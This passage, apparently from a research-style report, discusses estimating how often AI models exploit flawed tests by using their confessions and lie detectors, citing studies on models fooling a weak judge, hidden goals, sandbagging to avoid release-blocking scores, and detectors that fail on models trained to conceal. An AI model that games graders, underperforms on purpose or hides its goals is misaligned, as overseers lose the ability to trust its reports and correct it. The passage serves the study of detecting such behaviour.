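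An experiment gave this argument some support. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and a weak AI judge that counted badly scored both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count. During the same training, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. This was a favorable case, though, because anyone can check a word count once they know about the problem from the confession, and a subtly flawed scientific analysis would be harder to check.

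Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The trained model was more likely to state that its bad behavior had violated an instruction, and less likely to express uncertainty about whether the behavior had occurred. When there was no bad behavior to confess, training changed little, because the model seldom made false admissions even before training. Results got worse on one test, in which a model can deliberately underperform to avoid a score that would block its release. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not disclose why. That counts as a confession only if the definition of the behavior leaves out the motive.

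Training a model to admit simple factual errors can also make it more likely to admit hidden goals. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then correctly stated whether its answer was true. They then gave it longer tasks with a second goal, such as getting a user to reveal an email address, and told it to keep that goal secret. The trained model nearly always admitted to the secret goal, which the original model never did, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of cases.

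In that experiment, however, the model's instructions contained the secret goal, and the researchers scored whether the model revealed the goal, not whether it had acted on it. A model that exploits a flaw without being told to has no such text to repeat. OpenAI has also worked on training agents to call a reporting tool when they misbehave covertly.

Training a model to report on its own behavior may also change that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict their own answers and found that the answers shifted, in one case so much that the model's predictions partly described how it had answered before the training. Li and colleagues saw no significant change in how often their model achieved its secret goals. Still, a developer should apply a rate based on confessions only to the model that made them.

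### Checking the answers against known cases

A developer can test a model's honesty more thoroughly than survey researchers can test people's. It can ask the model about the same known cases it uses to test monitors, then measure the rate of false denials in runs with a logged exploit and the rate of false admissions in clean runs. Human studies seldom measure both rates, because the people questioned are often all guilty or all innocent. As with monitors, when exploits are rare, even a low rate of false admissions can mean that a large share of admissions are false.

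The harder problem is whether honesty on the checked runs extends to the others. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors, which estimate whether a model believes its own statements, on different kinds of lying. Three of the detectors used a model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Their typical balanced accuracy was 0.81–0.85 on models that were only prompted to lie, but fell to 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on 13 models trained to conceal something.

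Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, s, and 1 − f, where f is the false-positive rate. A detector no better than chance scores 0.5. The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, s − f, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 0.65, s − f is 0.30, and an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate moves the prevalence estimate by about three points. At 0.52, s − f is 0.04, and the same error moves the estimate by about 25 points. A developer who had measured the detector only on prompted lies would expect much more accurate estimates than it could give.

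The fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. This judge had an advantage, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify that the models were lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that some circularity is unavoidable, because researchers must already know what the model believes to test a lie detector. They can therefore use only lies that are detectable in at least one setting.

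Another approach, the self-report probe, uses the model's internal activity instead of its answer. It adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed "Yes" to the end of a run, then examines the activity at that point. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such probes with a detector that used the activity produced while the model wrote its code, along with simple features of the finished files. For a typical problem, the detector scored an attempted exploit above an honest solution 99.7% of the time. It was more accurate and faster than the probes, so adding the question brought no advantage. The result comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose exploits were mostly visible in its files.

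Confessions also miss exploits that the model doesn't recognize as exploits. OpenAI found that nearly all of its model's missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or unnoticed mistakes, rather than an attempt to mislead. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but an exploit missed through confusion lowers the estimated prevalence as much as one the model lies about.

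Some of that confusion is avoidable. In one of Ozer and Nti's runs, DeepSeek reasoned that the tests must be "the source of truth" because it wasn't allowed to change them. After the researchers added guidance that the specification took priority and that the agent should report any conflict, none of the seven models exploited the faulty test in 280 runs. But developers can give such guidance only about conflicts they foresee. Barak and colleagues see a similar limit in confessions, since a model may answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

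A developer could estimate part of this loss by leaving one kind of planted exploit out of confession training and then asking the model about it. Suppose the model confesses to 90% of exploits of the kinds included in training and 40% of the kind left out. The 40% would be the safer estimate for unfamiliar exploits in ordinary work, though the model might recognize even fewer of those.
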